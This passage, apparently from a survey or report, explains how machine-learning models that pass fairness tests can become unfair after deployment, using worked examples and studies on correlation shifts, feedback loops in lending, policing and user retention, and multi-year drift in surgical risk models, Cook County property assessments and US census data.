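In the running example, the model passed because the groups were alike at launch. Many models pass because their developers trained them to do so on data in which the groups differed. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, showed why such models can easily stop passing. They define a correlation shift as a change in the correlation between group and true outcome. If the group sizes and the overall base rate stay the same, this correlation is proportional to the difference between the two groups' base rates. In the running example, it was zero at launch and about 0.22 after B's base rate had doubled.

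Suppose the agency trains a new model at that point and requires exact demographic parity. The new model behaves like the old one in group A, flagging 24% of applications. To reach 24% in group B, where 40% of applications are incorrect, it has to flag more selectively. It might catch only 54% of the incorrect applications and wrongly flag 4% of the correct ones, which would meet the parity requirement because 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.24.

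Then the reporting rules become simpler and B's base rate falls back to 20%. The selection rate in B is now 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.14, against 24% in A. The groups have the same base rate again, and the original model, which had no correction, would have flagged 24% of each. The gap exists only because the new model still corrects for a difference that has disappeared. Roh and colleagues give a small example with the same structure, in which the fair model was made less accurate to achieve parity, then lost parity without becoming more accurate.

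In their experiments, a fairness correction lost some of its benefit when the data changed. They trained models on artificial data and tested them on data in which the difference between the groups' base rates was half as large. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between one group's selection rate and the overall rate. An ordinary model scored 0.173 and one trained for demographic parity on the old data scored 0.048, so the outdated correction was still much better than none. The same training method scored 0.003 when they first resampled the old data to match the new correlation between group and outcome. When only a tenth of the original difference remained, the outdated correction scored 0.108 and the updated one again scored 0.003. On the COMPAS records, updating reduced the score only from 0.038 to 0.027, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

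Updating needs some recent outcomes but not many. Roh and colleagues trained on income data from the 1990s and tested on data from the 2010s. They used 1,000 recent records to estimate the new difference between men's and women's shares of high earners, and got 14.0 percentage points. The true figure was 14.7.

### Several changes at once

Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real populations change in more than one of these ways at once. The two medical cases that Schrouff and colleagues examined fit this pattern, although they compare different places rather than different years.

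The first case was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. On patients from 17 sites in two US states, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, which Schrouff and colleagues thought one could reasonably call fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. To find out why, they compared the two datasets. The Colombian patients were older. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency between the datasets. Among people who also had the same condition, the photographs differed. For one condition in older women, for example, a typical case had five images in Colombia and three in the United States. The data met none of the conditions for the US gap to carry over to Colombia.

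The other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units at a Boston medical centre and tested it on the centre's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units and better than others in the cardiac units. Anyone who tracked only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

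## How can a system's own decisions make it unfair?

A model's own decisions can change the population it makes predictions about, just as rising rents or stricter rules can. A hospital predicts which patients will have complications in order to treat them, and successful treatment makes the prediction wrong. Poor service drives customers away, a loan changes the borrower's finances, and a police patrol affects where officers record crime. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict because people act on them.

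Any of these effects can create a gap between groups that were equal at launch. Most of the evidence comes from proofs and simulations, which show how such a gap can arise but reveal little about how often this happens.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a model can become unfair even if the same kinds of people keep arriving. They give each person two possible outcomes, one with intervention and one without. They first assume that the recorded outcome is the one that goes with the decision the person received, so treating one patient has no effect on another. They also assume that only the decisions can change, while the population stays the same, including how people would respond to treatment.

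For people with given characteristics, let π be the probability that somebody intervenes, r₀ the risk of a bad outcome without the intervention and r₁ the risk with it. The risk that appears in the records is then:

recorded risk = (1 − π) × r₀ + π × r₁

A new model is meant to change how likely people are to receive an intervention. If the intervention lowers risk, this causes a concept shift, because the recorded risk changes even though the risk with the intervention and the risk without it stay the same.

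Demographic parity still holds because the inputs and the model have not changed, but true positive rates, false positive rates and precision also depend on the recorded outcomes. If these measures change by different amounts in two groups, equalized odds or equal precision fails.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict complications, which preventive care can avert, whereas an investigation can't change whether a welfare application was correct when it was submitted. The counts are the same as in the running example. Each group has 1,000 patients, and 200 of them will have a complication without preventive care. The model flags 160 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. Before launch, nobody got preventive care. Now every flagged patient gets it, and it prevents half of their complications in group A but only a quarter in group B, perhaps because the clinics near group B are short of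 staff.

In group A, the care prevents complications in 80 of the 160 patients the model correctly flagged, so they appear in the records as false positives. That leaves 80 true positives and 160 false positives. The 40 patients the model missed still have complications, so the true positive rate is 80 / 120 and the false positive rate is 160 / 880. In group B, the care prevents complications in 40 patients, which leaves 120 true positives and 120 false positives.

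| Measure | Both groups at launch | Group A with care | Group B with care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded complications | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Precision | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Here demographic parity still holds but equalized odds fails, the opposite of what happens when only the base rates change. This difference can help an auditor distinguish the two cases. If group A's patients had simply become healthier and the error rates had stayed the same, the model would now flag about 18% of them. It still flags 24%, which suggests the care is working.

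Care that works equally well in both groups can also break equalized odds. If group B had started with a base rate of 40% and the care had halved complications in both groups, the true positive rate would be 67% in both groups, but the false positive rate would be 18% in group A and 29% in group B. Mishler and Dalmasso find it perverse that the problem can grow with the model's influence on decisions, since people build such models to influence decisions.

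### Is the new gap real?

The model still finds 160 of the 200 patients at risk in each group, and group A has fewer complications than group B (120 against 160). Yet the model's error rates are now worse for group A. It misses a larger share of the group's recorded complications and flags more of the patients who stay well. This gap arises because the error rates count patients whom the care kept well as the model's mistakes.

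Trying to close this gap could do harm. To raise group A's recorded true positive rate to 75%, the hospital would have to flag about 171 of the 200 at-risk patients instead of 160. That would give more care to the group that already benefits more from it, and the difference in complications between the groups would grow from 40 to about 46.

In one of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations, a similar gap results from an attempt to help the disadvantaged group. A model uses income to predict which loan applicants will become homeowners, and its predictions are equally reliable for men and women. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of buying a home without a loan, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten. Loan officers then approve more low-income applicants of the sex with lower average incomes, so more of them buy homes. With the simulation's figures, if their approval rate rises from 30%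 to 90%, the share of correct predictions among those that say an applicant won't buy a home falls from 55% to 24%. The share stays at 55% for the other sex, so the model now fails its fairness criterion.

Mishler and Dalmasso instead define fairness criteria by the outcome each person would have had without the intervention. In the hospital, counterfactual equalized odds would require the model to flag the same share of each group among patients who would have a complication without care, and the same share of each group among patients who would not. The model flags 80% of the first set of patients and 10% of the second in both groups, before and after launch. Under the two assumptions, no change in treatment can alter these shares.

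The hospital can't observe this outcome for anyone it has treated. It knows that 160 flagged patients in group A stayed well, but not which of them stayed well because of the care. Records from before launch would help if nobody had received care then. The hospital could also withhold care from some flagged patients at random, but this is hard to justify. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) illustrates the ethical problem with a judge who decides bail by tossing a coin. Experiments are easier when the stakes are lower. *COPF* (2026), a paper on fairness in changing networks, warns that records of past decisions may not be enough to work out counterfactual outcomes. Its method therefore uses deliberate exploration and logs how likely each person was to be shown something.

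The counterfactual test would also miss that the care works half as well in group B, so the hospital's model would pass it. That difference probably matters more to patients than either error rate, but if a staff shortage causes it, changing the model's threshold is the wrong remedy. The hospital has to check both whom the model selects for care and how well the care works in each group.

### When badly served users leave

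Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services that people can stop using, such as speech recognition. Someone whom the software often misunderstands is more likely to give up on it, and then provides no data for training the next version. The size of each group follows a simple rule:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers

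The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. In the main simulation, the share who leave equals the error rate. Each of the two groups starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 newcomers per round. The model is a straight line that separates two kinds of case. There is a line that serves both groups about equally well, but the best line for either group is no better than guessing for the other.

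After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average error among the current users. At first the model treats the groups alike. Then, by chance, one group ends up with slightly fewer users, so the retrained model fits the other group slightly better, and more users leave the smaller group. After 500 rounds there is almost no data from that group.

The group shrinks as a share of users, but it can't disappear because newcomers keep arriving. Under the rule, a group with a constant error rate settles at a size equal to the number of newcomers divided by the share of users who leave. With an error rate of 50%, that is 2,000 users. If the other group's error rate fell to 2%, it would reach 50,000, or 96% of all users. Overall accuracy would then be 96%, compared with 80% if both groups had an error rate of 20%. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling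 for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that overall accuracy can improve in this way because the shrinking group counts for less in the average.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization as a remedy. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, on the data. The robust version minimises the worst average loss that could result from giving some examples more weight, within a limit. The limit depends on the size of the smallest group the developer wants to protect, but the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to it. In practice, the method gives no weight to examples with a loss below a cut-off η and minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)². Members of a badly served group have large losses, so they strongly influence the next model even when there are few of them. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

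Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on a tool that suggests the next word in a tweet. They paid 1,000 users to copy tweets in either African-American or Standard American English and give feedback. The robust version raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users willing to continue from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. This is better evidence than a pure simulation, but users only said whether they would continue, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from those answers. They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

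### When a fairness rule drives more people away

A developer who imposes a fairness criterion at every retraining can make this loop worse. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule for group sizes but lets the developer set a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness criterion, the best threshold for one group doesn't depend on the size of the other. Demographic parity links the two thresholds, so the developer has to compromise, and the compromise with the lowest average error favours the larger group. If errors make people leave, the smaller group shrinks and the next compromise favours the larger group even more. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, once a group's share of users starts to fall, it continues to fall. The same happens if the developer equalizes false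 positive rates or uses one threshold for everybody.

Suppose that users in the running example can leave, and that group B's base rate has already risen to 40%. The original model is wrong about 12% of group A and 14% of group B. The version corrected for demographic parity is wrong equally often about group A, but it is wrong about 21% of group B. If each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate and both gain the same number of newcomers, group B would settle at 46% of users under the original model and 37% under the corrected one. Retraining on the remaining users could then reduce group B's share further.

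In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, people left because of errors, so only equal error rates kept the groups in the same proportions as their newcomers. If people leave because of rejections, as job and loan applicants may, equal selection rates would be a better choice. Zhang and colleagues recommend finding out why people leave before choosing a criterion, though they admit that developers don't always know. Their experiments used artificial data and census records, and they simulated the departures in both.

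### When a loan harms the borrower

Decisions can also harm a group while meeting the chosen fairness criterion. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends to people with credit scores above a threshold. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The score therefore rises on average only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds. At a 50% chance, it falls by 37.5 points on average. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so if it seeks only profit, it lends to people whose scores will probably rise.

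If one group has lower credit scores, demographic parity may force a bank to lend to members of that group who are likely to default. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and the harm did not occur. Requiring equal true positive rates did not lower the average in either case. Whether parity helped or harmed the group depended on the bank's costs, which none of the usual fairness criteria include.

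Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed how those scores would change. They also assumed that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Creager and colleagues question this, because people who can't get a loan may run into other financial trouble. If they do, extra lending is less harmful than the model suggests. Liu and colleagues also find that parity is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

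More recent work is more optimistic about fairness rules. Valdrighi and colleagues adapt the same lending model and find, on credit-score data, that a fairer policy can also be better for the bank once borrowers' scores have changed. If the bank counts only its gains and losses on the loans it makes, a policy that gives fairness very little weight can do worse than a fairer one on profit, fairness or both, without doing better on either. When fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, the main condition for this is that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them less costly to the bank later than refusing them would. If the bank instead measures success by accuracy, its results can improve because applicants' finances have got worse, since people who clearly can't repay are easy to classify.

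### When the system chooses its own data

Police officers can only discover crime in places they visit, so a model trained on their records partly learns where they have been. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each region. Every day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching region and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in one region and 11% in the other. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run practically all patrols go to the second region, although a split in proportion to crime would send 48% to the first. If the two rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start.

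They then simulated two areas of Oakland, using past police records and estimates of drug use. Assigning patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. An auditor who compared the predictions with the crimes officers discovered might not notice a problem, because officers would have recorded no crimes in the area they had stopped visiting.

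The proposed correction is to discard more of the records from places the police visit often. If police go to one of two regions 90% of the time, the correction drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this moved the division of patrols between the regions towards the right one. But the correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed by area and type of crime.

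Employers face the same problem because they learn only how well the people they hired perform. In the welfare example, an agency that investigates only flagged applications learns that 160 of the 240 flagged in group B are incorrect, but learns nothing about the group's other 760 applications. If the number of incorrect applications that the model misses rose from 40 to 100, the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 62%, but the agency's records would look the same. Retraining on those records wouldn't correct the problem, because they contain none of the missed cases.

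### Where repeated retraining leads

Even when a developer has good data from everyone, retraining may not lead to a fair model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from the population it has changed gives the same model again. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes this roughly as predictions matching the outcomes they bring about rather than past data. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stable model can be very unfair.

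In one example, applicants from two groups are qualified if their original score is at least 0.5, but they can inflate their scores, and one group has 20 times the resources to do so. The developer responds by repeatedly raising the acceptance threshold until it settles at 0.625. The model then classifies everyone in the better-resourced group correctly but rejects 12% of the other group who are qualified but couldn't inflate their scores enough.

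Jin and colleagues also found a weakness in robust optimization, the remedy proposed by Hashimoto and colleagues. In a small example, each new model overcorrects for the group that the last one served worse, so the estimate alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. They propose instead adding a penalty based on the square of each group's loss. They prove that retraining then settles, provided that people don't react too strongly to the model and the loss function meets certain technical conditions. The penalty reduced the gaps between groups in tests on artificial data, credit records and images of handwritten digits, but the researchers had to simulate how people would react.

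A feedback loop can also make groups more equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* discusses work by Somerstep and colleagues in which a policy steers the population towards a state where both groups respond in the same way. Valdrighi and colleagues say this work shows that the effects of decisions can remove the usual conflict between fairness criteria. But *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* points out that such a policy relies on treating the groups differently, so somebody has to decide whether the eventual equality justifies the different treatment.

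Research on these questions is still sparse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, names three papers in its discussion of whether fair models stay fair, including those by Mishler and Dalmasso and by Jin and colleagues. Researchers have observed feedback in real systems, though. *COPF* cites a 2016 study by Su and colleagues of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which found that recommending friends of friends increased the inequality in popularity between users. Inequality between users is different from a gap between demographic groups. None of the studies of lending, policing or user retention described here followed a deployed system from a passed fairness test to a later failure.

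## How much does fairness move over years in real data?

Only a few studies have tracked fairness gaps over several years of real data, and their results differ by setting. Among surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals, some gaps widened over a decade while others stayed the same or narrowed. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the tax treatment of cheap and expensive homes shifted in both directions while the assessed values stayed the same. In US census data, the gaps barely changed over four years, although the models became less accurate.

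### Ten years of surgical patients

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained three models on operations performed in 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The inputs followed a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race. The researchers then checked the models each quarter from 2014 to 2023.

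The models had large gaps between women and men from the start. On the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy (the share of all predictions that are right) was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men. But its true positive rate was 18 points lower for women, so it missed a larger share of the women who went on to develop pneumonia. Only about 2% of patients developed it, so accuracy depended almost entirely on how rarely the model flagged patients who didn't develop pneumonia. It flagged a smaller share of these patients among women than among men. The gaps between Black and white patients were small. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher for Black patients, and the true positive rate was 3.4 points higher.

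Davis and colleagues did not set a pass mark. If they had allowed gaps of up to 10 points, all three models would have passed equalized odds between Black and white patients and failed it between women and men.

They kept one version of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its predicted risks became less reliable. For calibration, they measured the average distance between the predicted risks and the rates at which complications occurred. The gaps moved as follows:

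| Gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened for pneumonia, stable for readmission | Still widened for pneumonia, stable for readmission |
| Accuracy, women and men | Widened for all three outcomes | Close to its starting size for readmission, widened less for mortality, little or no change for pneumonia |
| Calibration, Black and white patients | No clear trend | No clear trend |
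| Calibration, women and men | Narrowed for pneumonia and mortality | Stable for pneumonia, but wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, especially Black patients. Since it had started out slightly more accurate for them, the gap probably closed and then reversed. The readmission model also got worse, but its gaps between Black and white patients stayed about the same. A fall in overall performance therefore doesn't show whether fairness has changed.

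The pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men widened, while its calibration gap narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed because the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Updating the model improved the predictions for both sexes but helped men more, so it left a wider calibration gap than not updating. A hospital that judged updates only by this gap would have rejected an update that helped both sexes. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of the medical literature, recommends setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality at all costs.

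### Why updating did not close the racial gap

Davis and colleagues designed the updates to imitate current practice, in which hospitals maintain one model for all patients. A detector monitored the whole population for worsening calibration. When it raised an alert, they used a statistical test to choose between leaving the model alone and applying one of three corrections, ranging from a uniform shift in the predicted risks to a flexible curve. Over the ten years, this procedure updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

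Each correction changes a patient's predicted risk using only the old prediction, so a Black patient and a white patient with the same score before the update have the same score after it. The update can reduce false alarms in both groups, but it can't correct an error that affects only one of them.

In the welfare example, after seasonal workers joined group B, the model wrongly flagged 10% of correct applications in group A and 15% in group B. If the agency then corrects everyone's scores in the same way and wrong flags fall by a fifth in each group, the rates become 8% and 12%. Both groups are better off, but the gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4. Similarly, updating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for Black and white patients without closing the gap between them.

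The same kind of update brought the readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men back almost to its starting size. But it also lowered the model's true positive rate below the original level, so the model missed more of the patients who would return to hospital. Davis and colleagues are inconsistent about how updating affected the same gap in the pneumonia model. They report no detectable effect in their results but say in their discussion that updating eased some of the drift.

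These trends are better evidence than a comparison of two dates, but they have limits. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Each quarter included about 3,700 operations on women, and fewer than 90 of those patients would have developed pneumonia, so a change in the true positive rate for women is much harder to detect than a change in accuracy. The researchers also built the models themselves and ran them on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

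### When the market moves and the values do not

Cook County's system was in real use. The county taxes each home in proportion to a value set by its assessor, and owners are treated equally if every assessed value is the same share of the home's market price. Cheaper homes have long had higher assessed values relative to their prices, so their owners pay more than their share. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measures this with the price slope:

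price slope = change in log(assessed value / sale price) per unit increase in log(sale price)

A negative slope means the tax falls too heavily on cheaper homes. At a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another is assessed at a 27% lower share of its price. Even a perfect assessor would get a somewhat negative slope, because a home that happens to sell for unusually little looks both cheap and over-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

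The county reassesses one of its three regions each year, so a home's assessed value normally stays fixed for three years. A new assessor replaced a system of simple regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and more detailed location data. The assessor first used the new model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. To estimate its effect in Chicago, Liu compared the change in the city's slope with the change over the same months in suburbs where the new model was not yet in use.

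The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.22 from −0.43, removing about half of the unequal treatment. Relative to a $543,000 home, the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, which would save its owner roughly $660 a year. The improvement remained after appeals, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions.

The size of the effect is convincing, but the estimate is less precise because the county has only three regions to compare. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 when it accounts for neighbourhoods' racial composition and 0.08 when it doesn't. The 2021 reform also included a step that directly adjusted values within price bands. The county dropped that step before Chicago's 2024 reassessment, but about 70% of the improvement remained.

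The next table separates drift from errors in new values. Drift is the change in the slope while a set of values stays in force. The last column gives the slope of the replacement values, measured on the same sales as the column before it.

| Region and period | Slope when the values were new | Slope of the same values three years later | Slope of their replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2018–2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
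| Chicago, 2021–2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Northern suburbs, 2019–2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Northern suburbs, 2022–2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Southern suburbs, 2017–2020 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Southern suburbs, 2020–2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |

In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 between 2017 and 2020, although the assessed values did not change. Liu attributes this to the housing market. Suppose the assessor values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 40% and the other's by 10%, the assessments are 93% and 91% of the prices. The unequal treatment has almost disappeared, even though the owners still pay tax on the same values. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose by 11% to 16% a year in those years, while prices in the most expensive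 fifth never rose by more than 10% a year.

The change from −0.46 to −0.38 is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06. If the two errors were independent, the change of 0.08 would be about one standard error of the difference. The evidence is stronger when Liu compares whole neighbourhoods, which leaves out differences between homes on the same streets. The slope across neighbourhoods moved from −0.23 to −0.05, a little over two standard errors by the same rough calculation. The explanation also predicts a change at this level, because prices in different neighbourhoods had diverged.

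By this calculation, the clearest drift in the table occurred in the northern suburbs after 2022, under the new model's values, and it disadvantaged owners of cheaper homes. The slope there fell from −0.21 to −0.30 in three years, a change of nearly three standard errors. Chicago's slope also worsened after the reform, from −0.20 to −0.26. The new model had made the tax fairer in Chicago, but market changes could still make its values less fair, as they could with the old values.

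### Why the new model erred in opposite directions

The reform had no detectable effect on the price slope in the southern suburbs. Between neighbourhoods, market changes had already removed the unequal treatment before the new model came into use in 2023, so there was little left to correct. The new values also had their own error.

According to Liu, the model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached by the end of the training data. Those values would be too low if prices then rose and too high if they fell. In Chicago, prices kept rising after the 2021 reassessment in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so homes there sold for more than the model's estimates. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023. These are changes in yearly averages, so they don't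 show how sharply prices turned. If prices had climbed steadily throughout 2022, they would have ended the year about 9% above that year's average. A 2023 average only 4% higher would mean that prices had fallen, leaving the new values too high.

Liu tested this by comparing each neighbourhood's past price growth with the error in its new values. In the southern suburbs, neighbourhoods whose prices had risen about 10% a year faster than others' had new values about 3% higher relative to sale prices. In Chicago in 2021, the new values of such neighbourhoods were about 8% lower. The fast-rising neighbourhoods were mostly cheap ones, so the errors linked to past growth helped owners of cheap homes in Chicago and hurt them in the southern suburbs.

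Part of Chicago's improvement therefore came from wrongly under-assessing cheaper neighbourhoods. In the comparison between neighbourhoods, the city's slope went from −0.12 under the old values to +0.10 under the new ones, so the reform went past equal treatment. The new model also predicted better, and the average error in Chicago fell from 40% of the sale price to 28%, with most of the gain in the cheapest neighbourhoods. In the southern suburbs, a 2020 reassessment had already brought the error down to 27%, and it stayed there in 2023.

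The market explanation fits the price data, but Liu could not rerun the county's model because its raw predictions are not public. Liu built two substitutes from the assessor's published data, a flexible model like the county's and a simple regression. The flexible model matched or slightly beat the regression from 2019 to 2022, but in 2023, when the trend broke, its error was 0.7 percentage points higher. Liu treats this as a plausible explanation for the missing accuracy gain, not a measurement of it.

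### Four quiet years in the census

The main evidence against large drift is older. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on nationwide US census records from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates between Black and white people stayed almost constant. So did the gap in true positive rates, which is the only gap that the equal opportunity criterion requires to be zero.

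Some of these models met a fairness criterion at the start. In the nationwide data, an ordinary model predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Using separate thresholds for the two groups cut this gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Ding and colleagues tried three kinds of correction and found that, with each one, a model that satisfied demographic parity on the 2014 data still satisfied it in 2018.

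The stability of demographic parity is not very surprising, because the model's inputs, such as jobs, schooling and working hours, change slowly across a whole country. The equal-opportunity result is more informative, because true positive rates also depend on who earns more than $50,000. A change that affected Black and white workers differently could have opened a gap in those rates, but none appeared. However, the data cover only four years and end before the pandemic, when the complication rates in the veterans' data became unusual.

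Moving a model to another state had much less predictable effects. Accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse, and a model corrected to meet demographic parity in one state could fail it in the next. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, found similar problems when they compared error rates between racial groups in the 2019 records. Models trained on a single state generally had larger gaps elsewhere than a model trained on the whole country. The model trained on Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people earned more than $50,000, seemed fair in how often it missed high earners, but only because it wrongly classed high earners across racial groups as low earners. States differ from each other far more than the country changed over four years, so results from moving a model between places are a poor guide to how fast it will drift in one place.

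Ding and colleagues looked at a longer period, training one model on a 1994 survey and another on a much larger survey from 2018. The true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people in the first model and 14.8 points lower in the second. This compares two models trained on different surveys, so it doesn't measure drift in either model, but it shows that retraining on newer and larger data may not shrink a gap.

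### Do fairness corrections hold up?

Ding and colleagues found that fairness corrections lasted, but a broader comparison found that they often did not. *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven fairness algorithms, which adjust the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. Combining these with four ordinary learning methods gave 22 corrected models. The researchers trained the models on earlier data from five datasets, then scored them on later data using ten fairness measures. No corrected model stayed both fair and accurate across all the datasets and measures.

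Models' fairness rankings could also reverse over time. In records from a course at an Australian university, one corrected model had the largest gap in selection rates of the models compared, both in the training period and in the years before the pandemic, but the smallest in 2020.

Deho and colleagues also asked whether larger changes in the inputs predict greater unfairness. They measured how far each group's inputs had moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the difference between the groups. In a second course, the inputs of the disadvantaged group, defined by citizenship, had moved 0.15 further than the other group's before the pandemic and 0.20 further in 2020. Yet for one corrected model, the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.07 to 0.05, and the gap in overall error rates went from 0.06 against the disadvantaged group to 0.07 in its favour. Across datasets, larger differences in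 input movement tended to accompany greater unfairness. Bank-fraud data in which the groups' inputs had moved almost equally produced little unfairness, while in the university course the gap on one measure was 0.28.

I would put limited weight on the exact figures. Two of the five datasets had no dates, so Deho and colleagues added the drift artificially, and the bank-fraud data are synthetic. Only the two university courses have real records spanning several years, with 1,427 and 1,246 students spread across three periods. Deho and colleagues retrained each model 200 times on resampled data but always tested it on the same later students. This shows how much the results vary with the training sample, but not with which few hundred students happened to enrol later. A gap of 0.06 that changes sign could easily be due to chance. They also assume that the same online activity predicted passing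 just as well in 2020 as before, which is doubtful for a year when teaching changed so much.

### How often, how far and in which direction

No study gives a rate at which fair systems become unfair, since the researchers chose the settings, often because they expected change. Fairness measures often moved in these settings, but not always. For the three models tested on the veterans' data, each compared by race and by sex, at least four of the six accuracy gaps widened, while two of the six calibration gaps clearly narrowed. In the six Cook County periods in the table, the slope moved towards equal treatment twice, moved away from it three times and stayed the same once. Almost nothing moved in the census data.

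The larger changes built up over years. The drift in the northern suburbs after 2022 took three years to make the price slope about 40% steeper. Changes can also come faster. Deho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Castelnovo and colleagues in which three fairness algorithms trained on banking data no longer met demographic parity a year after deployment. But they also cite a 2023 study by Gardner and colleagues, who moved ordinary models between universities and found almost no loss of fairness.

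In Cook County, relative price movements largely explain the direction of drift. If prices rise faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones while assessed values are fixed, the tax becomes fairer. Liu cites earlier work on Detroit, where prices fell faster than assessed values and the tax became much harsher on cheap homes. The direction of drift is easier to predict here than for most classifiers because the sale price is part of the fairness measure. For the models that Deho and colleagues tested, the size of the input change did not predict which group would lose.

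Very few of these systems had first passed a formal fairness test. Davis and colleagues set no pass mark, so the racial gap in their pneumonia model may have stayed within a 10-point tolerance even as it grew. Ding and colleagues started with models that met a criterion and kept meeting it, but nobody used those models to make decisions. The Cook County model affected people's taxes, but Liu describes no fairness test it had to pass before use. Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months, but it comes closer than any of these longer studies to following a system from a passed test into use.

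## What happens to a fairness audit when the model behind it is changed?

Unlike a hospital that updates its own risk model, an organisation that buys a language model as a service may not know when the model has changed. Its software requests a model by name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to and how it runs. Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. In product drift, the provider assigns the name to a different model, or retires the model so that customers have to move to another.

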